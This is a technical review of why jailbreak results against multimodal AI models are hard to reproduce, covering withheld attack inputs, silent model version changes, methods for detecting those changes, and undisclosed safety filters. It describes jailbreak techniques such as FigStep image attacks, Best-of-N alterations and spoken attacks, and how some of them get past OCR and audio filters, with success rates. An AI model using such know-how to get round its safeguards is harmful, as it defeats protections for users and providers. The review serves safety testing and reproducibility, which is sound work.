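In both studies, attacks rebuilt from the paper alone were too weak on average. The groups are small, and the attacks with code may differ from those without it in other ways. Still, a tester who rebuilds an attack without its code and gets a somewhat lower success rate should suspect a flaw in the rebuild before suspecting that the model was patched.

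Sheng and colleagues could often identify what was missing. The attack with the largest gap, 10.9 points, used a model trained to write its prompts, and that model had not been released. For an attack with a gap of 7.2 points, the missing pieces included a set of 1,000 prompts and the exact scoring thresholds.

The builder's experience also affects how well a rebuilt attack works. The team rebuilt another attack four times, each time giving the agents more records from earlier rebuilds of other attacks, and the success rate against the same open-weight model rose from 45.3% to 57.0%.

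Neither study rebuilt an adversarial image or recording. Fang and colleagues leave multimodal attacks to future work, noting that these would need different kinds of input and suitable judges. The errors could well be larger for these attacks, since the tester would have to guess the file's properties as well as the method.

### Why researchers withhold inputs, and what they can release instead

Researchers withhold working inputs mainly to prevent misuse, because anyone who downloads one can try it without understanding the method or doing any work. Provider terms and dataset licences can also restrict what researchers publish, and Sheng and colleagues say their releases will comply with both. A team that has reported a weakness may want to give the provider time to fix it first. Privacy can be another reason to withhold recordings. Peng and colleagues released 245,355 audio files but withheld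 the recordings of six PhD students reading harmful requests aloud.

Publishing inputs can also spoil them as a test, since a provider can train its model to refuse those particular files.

However, some conferences require researchers to release the materials behind their papers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that USENIX Security, a leading conference in the field, has this requirement.

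Chao and colleagues published their archive of attack prompts after sharing the prompts and results with leading AI companies. They give three reasons for publishing: the code for most jailbreak attacks is already public, search engines can find most of the information the requests ask for, and developers can use the prompts to train safer models. The first reason is persuasive for an attack with public code, but it doesn't apply to a new attack on a closed model when the researchers have released neither code nor inputs. Training on the prompts would also make them less useful as a lasting test, although a tester could still use the published method to make new ones.

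For each attack, the JailbreakBench archive holds the prompts, the model's answers, the judge's verdicts, the attack's settings and the number of queries. A later tester can replay the prompts or have a different judge score the old answers. The archive covers only text, and a multimodal version would also need to keep the original image and audio files.

The archive also shows why an old prompt's failure is hard to interpret. One popular template succeeded on 90% of requests with the open-weight model Vicuna and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI probably patched it because it was so well known. But the template also failed every time on Meta's Llama 2, so complete failure does not by itself show that OpenAI patched it.

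Sheng and colleagues plan to release their general software openly, but to clean up high-risk attack code or restrict it to verified academic researchers. Restricted access, which the MLCommons benchmark also uses, preserves the exact inputs, but it can shut out independent testers and works only while someone handles requests.

Releasing attack materials after a delay avoids the need for a gatekeeper to approve access. HarmBench, another jailbreak benchmark, released its attack prompts some time after the first version of its paper. If the delay is long, however, the version of a closed model that the prompts worked on may be gone by the time anyone else can try them.

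Researchers can also publish a hash of each withheld file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel or audio sample almost certainly produces a different hash, so a tester who later obtains the file can compute its hash and confirm that it is the original. The hash doesn't help anyone rebuild the file, and it won't match a copy that someone has resized or compressed, even if that copy still works as an attack.

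*VisInject* (2026), a study of image attacks, stores its judge's results in a public dataset, where each result can be looked up by a hash of the question and pair of answers. Anyone can therefore recalculate the paper's figures without sending any queries. This checks the calculations but cannot show whether the model would still give the same answers.

Finally, researchers can release the inputs that failed along with those that worked. A peer reviewer of a jailbreak dataset, whose review appears in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), suggested this because failed attempts are useful for training and further analysis. Releasing them also helps later testers avoid a misleading comparison. If each of 1,000 inputs has a 10% chance of working on any one try, about 100 will succeed when each is tried once. If the researchers publish only those 100, a tester who sends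 each of them once to the same, unchanged model will get about ten successes and may conclude that the provider has blocked most of the attack. A tester with all 1,000 would again get about 100 successes and see that the success rate had not changed.

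## Finding out which model version is answering

A tester who has recovered the original inputs still needs to know which model will receive them, and the model's name is often not enough to tell. The provider can point an alias at a new version, change the system behind a name that should stay fixed, update its app but not its API, or retire the model.

### How a name and a model come apart

An alias is a name, such as gpt-4o, that the provider may point at a newer version. A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI pointed the aliases gpt-audio-mini and gpt-realtime-mini at December 2025 snapshots on 13 January 2026. Testers could still reach the October 2025 versions by their dated names until 23 July, the shutdown date in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI introduced another alias, chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT,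 on 5 May 2026. By 24 November, it had announced five more versions without giving dated names for the old ones, so testers could not go back to them.

A new model version can behave very differently in a safety test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. Kaplan adds that Kirgis and colleagues did not report the smallest difference they could reliably measure, so it is hard to tell how much of the reversal was chance.

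A system can also change without switching to a new version. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models encoded images and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tried an image attack on GPT-6 Sol on 23 September was testing a model that understood images less well than the one offered under the same name a week later. OpenAI had made a similar fix to GPT-5.4 in March. In February, it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the software that runs it, and said the weights had not changed. These announcements list only undated model names, so it is unclear whether dated snapshots change in the same way.

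An app and an API can run different versions of a model under the same name. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that ChatGPT used a custom version of GPT-4o, which had received five major updates by May 2025. An app's system prompt can change too. In 2025, xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these changes and a bad update for the other.

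Retirement is the easiest of these events to notice, because the model name stops working. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but models with "preview" in the name may be retired with as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

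### Which GPT-4V and GPT-4o names still work

OpenAI has retired or will soon retire most of its models in the studies discussed so far. The dates below come from *Deprecations* and OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements in November 2026.

| Model name | Connection to published tests | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-vision-preview | Chen and colleagues' re-test of FigStep | Shut down 6 December 2024 |
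| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | Later GPT-4 version that accepts images | Scheduled to shut down 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | First GPT-4o snapshot | Scheduled to shut down 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Later GPT-4o snapshots | Available until 14 January 2027 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Alias that followed GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Shut down 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-4o-audio-preview-2024-10-01 | *AHELM* benchmark | Shut down 10 October 2025 |
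| gpt-4o-audio-preview | Undated name for the audio model in *AHELM* | Shut down 7 May 2026 |

The November list no longer includes the two models scheduled to shut down on 23 October, which suggests that OpenAI shut them down as planned. *AHELM* also tested a December 2024 audio snapshot, which has no entry of its own.

Nobody can now repeat either FigStep test of GPT-4V through OpenAI's standard interface. The 48% that FigStep reports for GPT-4o is only slightly easier to reproduce, because the paper does not name a snapshot. A tester can try the two snapshots that remain, but OpenAI is due to retire them on 14 October 2026. It gave three months' notice, half the usual minimum for a generally available model.

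The plain name gpt-4o is also ambiguous. Ristea and Mavroudis confirmed that it pointed to the August 2024 snapshot in spring 2026. That snapshot did not exist when GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the name must have pointed to a different one then.

On Azure, Microsoft planned to upgrade customers' GPT-4V deployments automatically to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, rather than simply close the preview model. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Model retirements* warned that the upgrade would remove several preview features, including one for reading text in images. A tester who repeated an attack like FigStep on the same Azure deployment after the upgrade would have been testing a different model, possibly without a text-reading step used in the first test.

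### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known case of a model changing while keeping the same name is the update that made GPT-4o too agreeable. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, hoping to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective" (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that, besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI attributed the problem partly to giving too much weight in training to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings.

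OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. By the next day it had restored the earlier version for all free users, and paying users got it later that day. For several hours, two people who chose GPT-4o in ChatGPT could have been using different versions, depending on whether they paid.

Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of GPT-4o's persona and reasoning. This seems too broad, because OpenAI's statements describe a change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update may not have affected a test run through the API with gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Whether it affected chatgpt-4o-latest is harder to know, since OpenAI created that name to give developers whichever GPT-4o version ChatGPT was using. Someone repeating a jailbreak result from that week would need to know the date, the access route, the exact model name and, for the app, the account type.

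### When a name is stable enough for a claim

Ristea and Mavroudis offer a formal way to say what went wrong. They treat a name as something that leads to a configuration, which is their term for every part of the deployed system that may materially affect the behaviour under test. If r is the process that turns a name i into a configuration, the name is stable over a context C when

r(i; c) = the same configuration, for every observation c in C

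The context can be a period of time, a region, a group of users or a combination of these. A model name can therefore be stable for a week but not for a year, or for paying users but not for everyone.

A safety claim is bound if the model name it uses refers to the same system wherever and whenever people will use the claim, and if that name still gives access to a working system. Otherwise the claim is unbound. An unbound claim may still be true of the system the researchers tested, but later testers cannot use the name to reach that system.

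Suppose a team had found in December 2025 that gpt-audio-mini refused 90% of a set of harmful recordings. Anyone checking the result under that name in February 2026 would have reached a different snapshot, because the alias had moved in January. If the team had reported the dated name, gpt-audio-mini-2025-10-06, others could have tested the same model until OpenAI retired the snapshot in July, provided that nothing material changed behind the name.

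It is hard to decide which changes are material. A provider that moves a model to faster hardware has changed the configuration, but if the answers stay the same, few people would want to throw out earlier safety results. Ristea and Mavroudis do not say how large an effect a change must have before it counts. This matters because their own measurements show that something changed, but not whether it affected the answers.

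### What OpenAI's system fingerprints show

One of OpenAI's older interfaces returns a short code called a system fingerprint with each answer. OpenAI says this code identifies the backend configuration that handled the request, and has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed. If a dated snapshot always ran on one configuration, identical requests should keep returning the same code.

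Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, split equally among six model names. For each measurement, they sent the same text prompt 100 times with the same settings, including temperature 0 and a fixed seed. All requests came from one account in the United States, so differences between the codes should come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Type of name | Share with the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
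|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the most stable dated snapshot returned 37 different fingerprints in two months, so a tester who compares today's fingerprint with one in an old paper will probably find a mismatch, whether or not the model has changed.

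As a set, however, the codes contain some information about the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94% of the codes seen for that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared none with any other model name. A tester who collects many codes for an alias and for each dated snapshot over the same period can probably work out which version the alias leads to.

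This method may not be available for long. OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses interface. The company has never documented exactly what the code covers, so nobody outside it can tell whether a new code means different weights, a software update or another group of machines.

### Testing for a change with log-probabilities

A more direct approach is to check whether the model's output has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) does this with a one-letter prompt and a one-token answer. A token is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens.

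These log-probabilities are far more informative than the chosen token. If a model's probability of answering "Hello" falls from 80% to 60%, a tester would need many answers to notice the drop, but the log-probability shows it almost immediately. Log-probabilities also vary slightly between identical requests because of how servers process them, so the test has to distinguish a lasting shift from this noise.

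1. The tester sends the letter "x" to the endpoint N times, asking for one token of output and the log-probabilities.
2. Later, the tester sends the same request another N times.
3. If a token is missing from one response but present in others, the tester gives it the lowest log-probability in that response. Its true value cannot be higher, or it would have been on the list.
4. For each token, the tester averages the log-probability over the earlier responses and, separately, over the later ones.
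5. The tester takes the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and then averages these differences over all n tokens:

   S = (1/n) × Σ |earlier average for token i − later average for token i|

6. To see how large S could be by chance, the tester mixes all 2N responses together, splits them at random into two groups of N, and calculates S again. Repeating this many times gives a p-value, which is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

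If the averages for two tokens move from −0.2 to −0.5 and from −1.8 to −1.3, S is (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4. If only 1% of random splits give an S of 0.4 or more, the endpoint has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues first tried the test on five open-weight models, making 58 altered versions of each by retraining it slightly, removing some of its weights or adding noise to them. The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. Model equality testing, an established method that compares whole answers, reliably detected removal only when about half the weights were gone.

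Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Model equality testing scored 0.670, and repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. The margin over the algebra questions could be due to chance, but at GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks costs $0.14 with log-probabilities and $332 with the questions.

All three methods performed poorly at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, a technique that takes less compute and makes much smaller changes to a model. If a provider blocked a jailbreak with a similarly small update, the test might miss it.

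The team then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers, sending a request every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints, which they followed for a combined 6.9 years.

The other three changes included one on xAI's Grok 4 and one on GPT-4o as served by Azure. OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 showed no change over roughly the same months. The Azure model name had no date, so Microsoft may have moved it to a newer version. Either way, a tester cannot assume that a model is unchanged on Azure just because it is unchanged at OpenAI.

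No provider confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one suspected change may have been superficial, because the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

The results for open-weight models matter to anyone who uses one of these models as an anchor. The weights are public, but a company that hosts the model can still change them or how it runs them. The model is a reliable fixed point only if the tester runs a saved copy with the same software and settings each time.

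### Why fingerprints changed and log-probabilities did not

Ristea and Mavroudis saw 129 fingerprints from gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in two months, while Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in its log-probabilities in about half a year. The simplest explanation for the difference is that OpenAI runs the snapshot on many slightly different configurations that give nearly the same output. The fingerprint would then change with the configuration while the log-probabilities stayed nearly the same. This is an inference, because the studies covered different periods and neither collected both measurements from the same requests.

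The monitoring could also have missed changes at OpenAI, where it detected none, because it used a much stricter rule than the laboratory test. The team compared each day's responses with the previous day's. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average. This rule might well miss a single step of fine-tuning or an update that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks.

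The number of endpoints also limits the conclusion. If large changes happened at random, at an average of 0.43 per endpoint per year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years. The data therefore fit anything from no large changes to about one every two years on each endpoint. They do not support the claim that OpenAI's dated snapshots change drastically every few weeks.

The larger problem for multimodal jailbreaks is that the prompt, the letter "x", does not go through the image encoder or any audio processing and would not trigger a safety filter. If a provider repaired only its image encoder, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, this test would probably not detect the change. A new filter that blocked pictures of harmful text could reduce an attack's success rate to zero without changing the log-probabilities for "x".

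In principle, a tester could send a harmless picture or recording and track the log-probabilities of the answer's first token. This could reveal changes to the encoder, but it would still miss changes to a filter that reacts only to harmful material. Chauvin and colleagues used only text, so nobody knows how much these values normally fluctuate with images or sound.

Many services do not return log-probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned them. GPT-6 Astra does not, according to OpenAI's changelog. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots that return them will shut down on 14 January 2027.

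### Tests that use only the model's answers

Asking a model what it is, though the simplest test, is not a reliable way to identify it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. A system prompt could also make every substitute model give the name of the model it replaced.

Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2025, compares many written answers from two systems. In the version that Chauvin and colleagues tried, the tester sends 25 prompts several times each and checks whether answers from different systems differ more than answers from the same system. The method needs no special access and can also compare one endpoint at two different times. Gao and colleagues used it to show that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models did not match Meta's published weights.

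The method works less well for small changes, where it scored 0.670, and it can raise false alarms when the conversations differ. When Tian compared each model's answers in new conversations with its answers late in long ones, the test wrongly reported a different model in 55% to 100% of trials for all nine models. Testers who repeat a multi-turn attack should therefore compare answers only after identical conversation histories.

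A cheaper test relies on the fact that models are bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, one model may favour 47 and another 42. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages and compared how often each model gave each answer. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test rejected the right model 7.3% of the time and accepted a wrong one at the same rate. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, both error rates were 10.6%.

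The access route can also matter considerably. In Bruckner's data, the answers of GPT-4 on Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI differed by 0.39 on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (no overlap). For comparison, two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.14, and the answers of two different models by 0.46. The cause could be harmless, such as a different setting or an updated version, but a tester should not treat the two routes as interchangeable.

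These error rates are for telling different models apart. A safety update could well change a model's answers to harmful requests without changing the random number it picks most often. Bruckner also did not measure how the answers drift over several months, and left out models that always reason before answering, because their hidden reasoning may affect which number they pick.

Tests run with reasoning on can also miss a real change in a model's behaviour. Kaplan trained an open-weight reasoning model on increasing amounts of harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers to the test questions hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they got steadily worse. Two tests of the same model with different reasoning settings are therefore not a fair comparison.

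A stronger test is available for open-weight models. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model, calculates how unlikely that copy would be to produce each returned answer, adjusts for the provider's temperature setting, and counts the answers that still look too unlikely. With 200 requests, 10% of which went to a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It wrongly flagged endpoints that made no substitution at most 6.9% of the time. It did badly when the substitute was closely related to the advertised model, and in the one case where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it almost never detected the substitution.

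Mei and colleagues' test needs the model's weights, so it cannot identify the version of GPT-4o or any other closed model. In a jailbreak reproduction, a tester can use it to check an anchor model that they have to rent from a hosting company.

Tian's own test, LINEUP, works on closed models. For each answer from a reseller, the tester sends the same conversation to the official service several times and checks whether the reseller's answer stands out. On two closed models, the test wrongly flagged an honest service 5.6% of the time and caught 81% of substitutes after four turns. It cannot compare today's model with last year's, because both services must be running at the time of the test.

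| Test | What the tester needs | Main limitation for repeating a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| System fingerprints | A field that OpenAI is phasing out | Codes change even when the output may not |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from the service | A text prompt misses image and audio processing and most filters |
| Model equality testing | Many answers from both dates | Often misses small changes |
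| Single-token distributions | About 120 or more one-word answers from both dates | Untested on updates to one model and on models that always reason |
| API-TAIL | Answers and the model's weights | Does not work on closed models |
| LINEUP | Current access to the official service | Cannot test against an older version |

Few of these options may remain for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which returns no log-probabilities, has no public weights, and does not let developers turn off its reasoning. To check whether it has changed since an earlier test, an outsider would have to compare ordinary answers from the two dates, as model equality testing does. This requires somebody to have saved enough answers from the earlier test.

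### A check to run before and after an attack

A tester cannot determine exactly which system is answering unless the provider supplies cryptographic proof of what it is running. But a short routine can catch many changes and give the next tester a baseline.

1. Look up the model name. Use a dated snapshot if there is one, and save the provider's changelog and retirement list. OpenAI's list of available models also has an optional field for the shutdown date, which a program can check automatically.
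2. Choose one access route and keep to it. Record the service, region, account type and reasoning setting, along with the model name and any fingerprint that comes back with each answer.
3. Before the attack, collect a set of harmless test answers. If the service returns log-probabilities, 24 one-letter requests spread over a day match one day of Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring. If not, about 120 one-word answers on Bruckner's pattern will do for a model that can answer without reasoning. For other models, save repeated full answers to a fixed set of prompts.
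4. Add a harmless picture or recording in the same format and size as the attack files, and ask the same simple question about it many times. This gives at least some chance of noticing a change in image or audio processing.
5. Collect the whole set a second time before starting, and compare the two. Kaplan calls this a null test. It shows how much the answers differ when, as far as anyone knows, nothing has changed.
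6. Run the attack, then collect the set again. If the answers from before and after differ clearly more than the two sets from before did, the system probably changed during the test, and the tester should not combine the results into one success rate.
7. Publish the harmless prompts, files and raw answers with the results. They carry none of the risk of releasing the attack itself.

An attack test that lasts several days needs version checks in the middle as well as at the start and end. Someone who checked GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and again on 30 April could have found the same model both times and missed an update that was released and withdrawn in between.

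## Preprocessing and safety filters that the provider does not describe

A change in how a service processes requests can make an attack start or stop working, even if the model stays the same. Before a request reaches the model, the service may read the words in a picture, clean up a recording, add instructions or block the request. OpenAI describes some of these stages in its documentation and in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. But its cards for GPT-4V, GPT-4o and ChatGPT Images 2.0 give no version numbers for the filters, so a tester cannot use the cards to check whether a filter has changed since an earlier test.

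### A filter that reads the words in a picture

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a filter aimed at attacks like FigStep. A filter that checks only typed text will miss a harmful request written in an image. OpenAI therefore checks the typed text and also uses optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from images, then calculates moderation scores for the extracted text.

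OpenAI does not say what score triggers action, or whether the system then blocks the request or only flags it. Elsewhere in the card, it says its text classifiers support enforcement after the fact, so a high score may not have stopped a request immediately.

OpenAI also tested GPT-4V and its "refusal system" on screenshots of text requests, and reports reaching its target of 100% refusals. Two months later, Gong and colleagues reported a 34% success rate for FigStep. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Gong and colleagues used different questions and tried each one ten times.

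The FigStep variant that reached 70% was meant to get past this filter. The increase suggests that the filter had been stopping some attacks, but the variant also changed the picture the model received. OpenAI had separately trained GPT-4V to refuse harmful combinations of words and pictures, and in its internal tests the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. The variant may have got past this training instead of the filter, or it may have got past both.

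OpenAI also says its system rejects CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, for safety reasons. Many CAPTCHAs show distorted text, so the system might reject an attack image with distorted lettering because of its appearance, regardless of its wording.

### How much a result can depend on filters

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for separate filters. The product generates images, so the figures do not carry over directly to models that answer questions about images. One filter checks the request before it reaches the image generator. A separate safety model then checks all of the generator's inputs and the finished image.

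OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, had an AI grader identify the pictures that broke its policy, and measured how many of those pictures each layer of filtering detected. Readers can use these counts to calculate how often a forbidden picture would have reached the user with different filters active.

| Filters working | Standard mode (3,112 pictures) | Thinking mode (6,944 pictures) |
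|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt filter only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Image filter only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In standard mode, turning off both filters would make the attack prompts about 25 times as successful without any change to the model. The standard mode produced forbidden pictures more than three times as often as the other mode, but the two would look almost equally safe to an outside tester who saw only the final pictures.

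OpenAI writes that it has "continuously improved" the system but does not date the individual changes. The catch rates therefore describe the filters around April 2026, and a tester who gets a different result in December cannot tell from the card whether the filters have changed.

Azure customers can set the strictness of content filters separately for prompts and answers, and for each category of harmful content, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. Two testers using the same model on Azure may therefore have different filters. Microsoft also says its filtering system does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. Someone who repeats a text attack as audio should check whether the same filter still applies.

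Google's Gemini interface has an optional safety filter. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that sends many altered versions of each request. The researchers turned the filter off because they reasoned that a real attacker would do the same. This is sensible for measuring what an attacker could achieve through the interface, but a tester who leaves the filter on could get a lower success rate from the same model.

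### What happens to a recording

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes several checks on voice conversations. OpenAI transcribes what the user and the model say, runs its text moderation model on the transcripts, and blocks the output for certain high-severity categories. It also blocks the output if the transcript of the user's speech contains erotic or violent language.

Another classifier checks GPT-4o's voice as it answers. To keep the model from imitating other people, it ends the conversation if the voice differs from the one the user selected. In OpenAI's tests, 4% of the classifier's alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may disconnect more non-English conversations than necessary. A tester who compares an attack across languages could mistake these disconnections for better protection against harmful requests.

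The card came out in August 2024, about three months after Shen and colleagues tested their spoken attack on the ChatGPT app, so it cannot show which of these checks were already running in May.

Poor sound can also make an attack more successful. OpenAI found anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and low-quality recordings weakened GPT-4o's safeguards, as did interrupting the model while it was speaking. Playing an attack through a loudspeaker could therefore lower its success rate by damaging the attack or raise it by weakening the safeguards.

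Some services, such as OpenAI's Realtime interface for voice applications, can reduce noise in the audio before it reaches the turn detector or the model. According to OpenAI's *Client Secrets*, noise reduction is off by default, but developers can turn it on. Small changes to audio can greatly affect whether an attack works. When Hughes and colleagues sped up recordings by 10% before applying alterations that had worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the attacks became about ten times less reliable.

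By default, the turn detector ends the speaker's turn after a silence, but OpenAI also offers a mode that uses the speaker's words to estimate whether they have finished. The choice of mode can determine whether the model receives all of an attack that contains pauses, like the long jailbreaks that the ChatGPT app cut off in Shen and colleagues' test. Developers using the Realtime interface can turn the detector off and mark the end of the recording themselves.

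Hughes and colleagues found that lowering the temperature reduced their success rate more for audio than for text or images. They suggested that "significant filtering" of the audio might have weakened the effect of their alterations. The appendix they cite mentions only voice activity detection, not a safety filter. Turn detectors use voice activity detection to separate speech from other sound.

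Their harmless tests fit that explanation. When asked about clips with added noise or music, GPT-4o detected a difference but misidentified it, while Gemini recognised the music every time. GPT-4o may have received only part of the non-speech sound, or it may have been poor at describing it. Either could explain the result without a filter for harmful content.

### Settings, instructions, routing and accounts

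Image scaling is well documented, but the default setting works differently across models. Under OpenAI's published rules, a 4096 × 4096 pixel image sent at the default "auto" setting is scaled to 768 × 768 for GPT-4o, 1600 × 1600 for GPT-5.4 and 3200 × 3200 for GPT-5.5, while GPT-6 Astra receives it at full size. Hughes and colleagues used the low-detail setting for GPT-4o, so anyone repeating their image attack should do the same. The setting can greatly affect how well a model understands an image. OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* reports that GPT-5.5 answered 65.2% of 1,730 image questions correctly at "low" and 79.0% at "auto".

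System prompts can differ even when two testers write none of their own. If a developer leaves the instructions blank in the Realtime interface, OpenAI supplies default ones and shows them at the start of the session, where a tester can save them. During the limited alpha test of Advanced Voice Mode in the ChatGPT app, OpenAI added instructions telling the model not to sing, according to its GPT-4o card.

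Changing the system prompt can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Hughes and colleagues attacked Cygnet, a GraySwan model with several undisclosed defences. Their attack succeeded on 5% of requests with no system prompt and on 67% with one written for the attack.

OpenAI also drops the oldest messages by default when a Realtime conversation exceeds the model's input limit. An attack that sets up a story in its first turn could then fail because the model no longer receives that turn. Developers can turn off this truncation, and the service then returns an error instead.

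The model named in a request may not produce the whole response. When someone asks GPT-6 Astra for a picture, it uses an image-generation tool, which OpenAI says chooses the image model. OpenAI's GPT-Live voice models can also pass harder tasks to other models. A tester who records only the name in the request may attribute the result to the wrong model.

Finally, a provider can act against the tester's account. OpenAI says that it monitors use and acts on violations in both ChatGPT and its API. It sometimes suspends an account when its image system detects repeated misuse. A safety tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests can look much like someone misusing the service. If OpenAI suspends the account, the tester should record that the test ended early and contact the company, rather than open a new account to continue, which would evade enforcement.

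Ordinary rate limits can also reduce the number of requests a study tests. Because of them, Hughes and colleagues tried only 74 of their 159 requests on GPT-4o's audio in one part of their study. They also thank two people for access to OpenAI's voice interface and for engineering support, so their access may have differed from an ordinary customer's.

### Using harmless controls to locate a refusal

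A harmless control is a request that keeps one part of an attack and replaces the harmful part with something innocent. For example, Shen and colleagues attached a one-plus-one question to old jailbreaks. When the ChatGPT app refused, the jailbreak text must have been the trigger, because the sum is harmless.

This control identifies what triggered the refusal, but not which part of the system refused. Shen and colleagues suspected a separate detector because earlier research on text jailbreaks had suggested that OpenAI used one. OpenAI could also have trained the model itself to refuse these well-known texts.

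A tester can run a control for an image attack by keeping the picture size, typeface and typed instruction and replacing the harmful words with an ordinary question. If the model answers correctly, it can read the picture, and the format alone does not cause a refusal. If the service refuses, the cause is probably the format or the typed instruction. A correct answer does not rule out a filter that reacts only to harmful words, or routing by content, in which the service sends suspicious requests to a different model from the one that answered the control.

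For audio inputs, the tester can also check what arrived. OpenAI's *Realtime* documentation describes a command that returns the user's audio after noise reduction and turn detection. If the end of a harmless test recording is missing, the same steps may have cut off the question in the original attack. An intact recording shows that the sound survived these two steps, but not how the model interpreted it.

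An error code that names a content filter is the clearest evidence available of filtering. On Azure, the code usually also shows which stage acted. Other codes have nothing to do with safety, such as the one OpenAI returns when it rejects an image that is still too large after resizing.

A tester also cannot tell from an incomplete answer alone whether a filter cut it off. In *Issues with gpt-realtime today?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that the service marked a very short voice response as incomplete. The service said the response had reached the limit of 4,096 output tokens, although it was nowhere near that long. A tester who saved only the word "incomplete" might have blamed a filter. A filter can also act without producing an error code, because a service can return the filter's refusal as ordinary text.

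A stock reply such as "I can't assist with that" is weak evidence of a separate filter, even if different requests draw exactly the same sentence. A filter may have supplied it, but models can also learn stock refusals. When OpenAI trained GPT-4V, it counted only short refusals as having the correct style, and the share of refusals to requests for illicit advice that had this style rose from 44.4% to 72.2%.

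A fixed safety message does not show that the safeguard acted in time. Hughes and colleagues found that 90% of the Cygnet answers their AI judge marked as harmful included a notice that the model had been stopped. Cygnet had often given harmful information before the notice appeared. A judge that looked only for the notice would have counted these answers as successful blocks.

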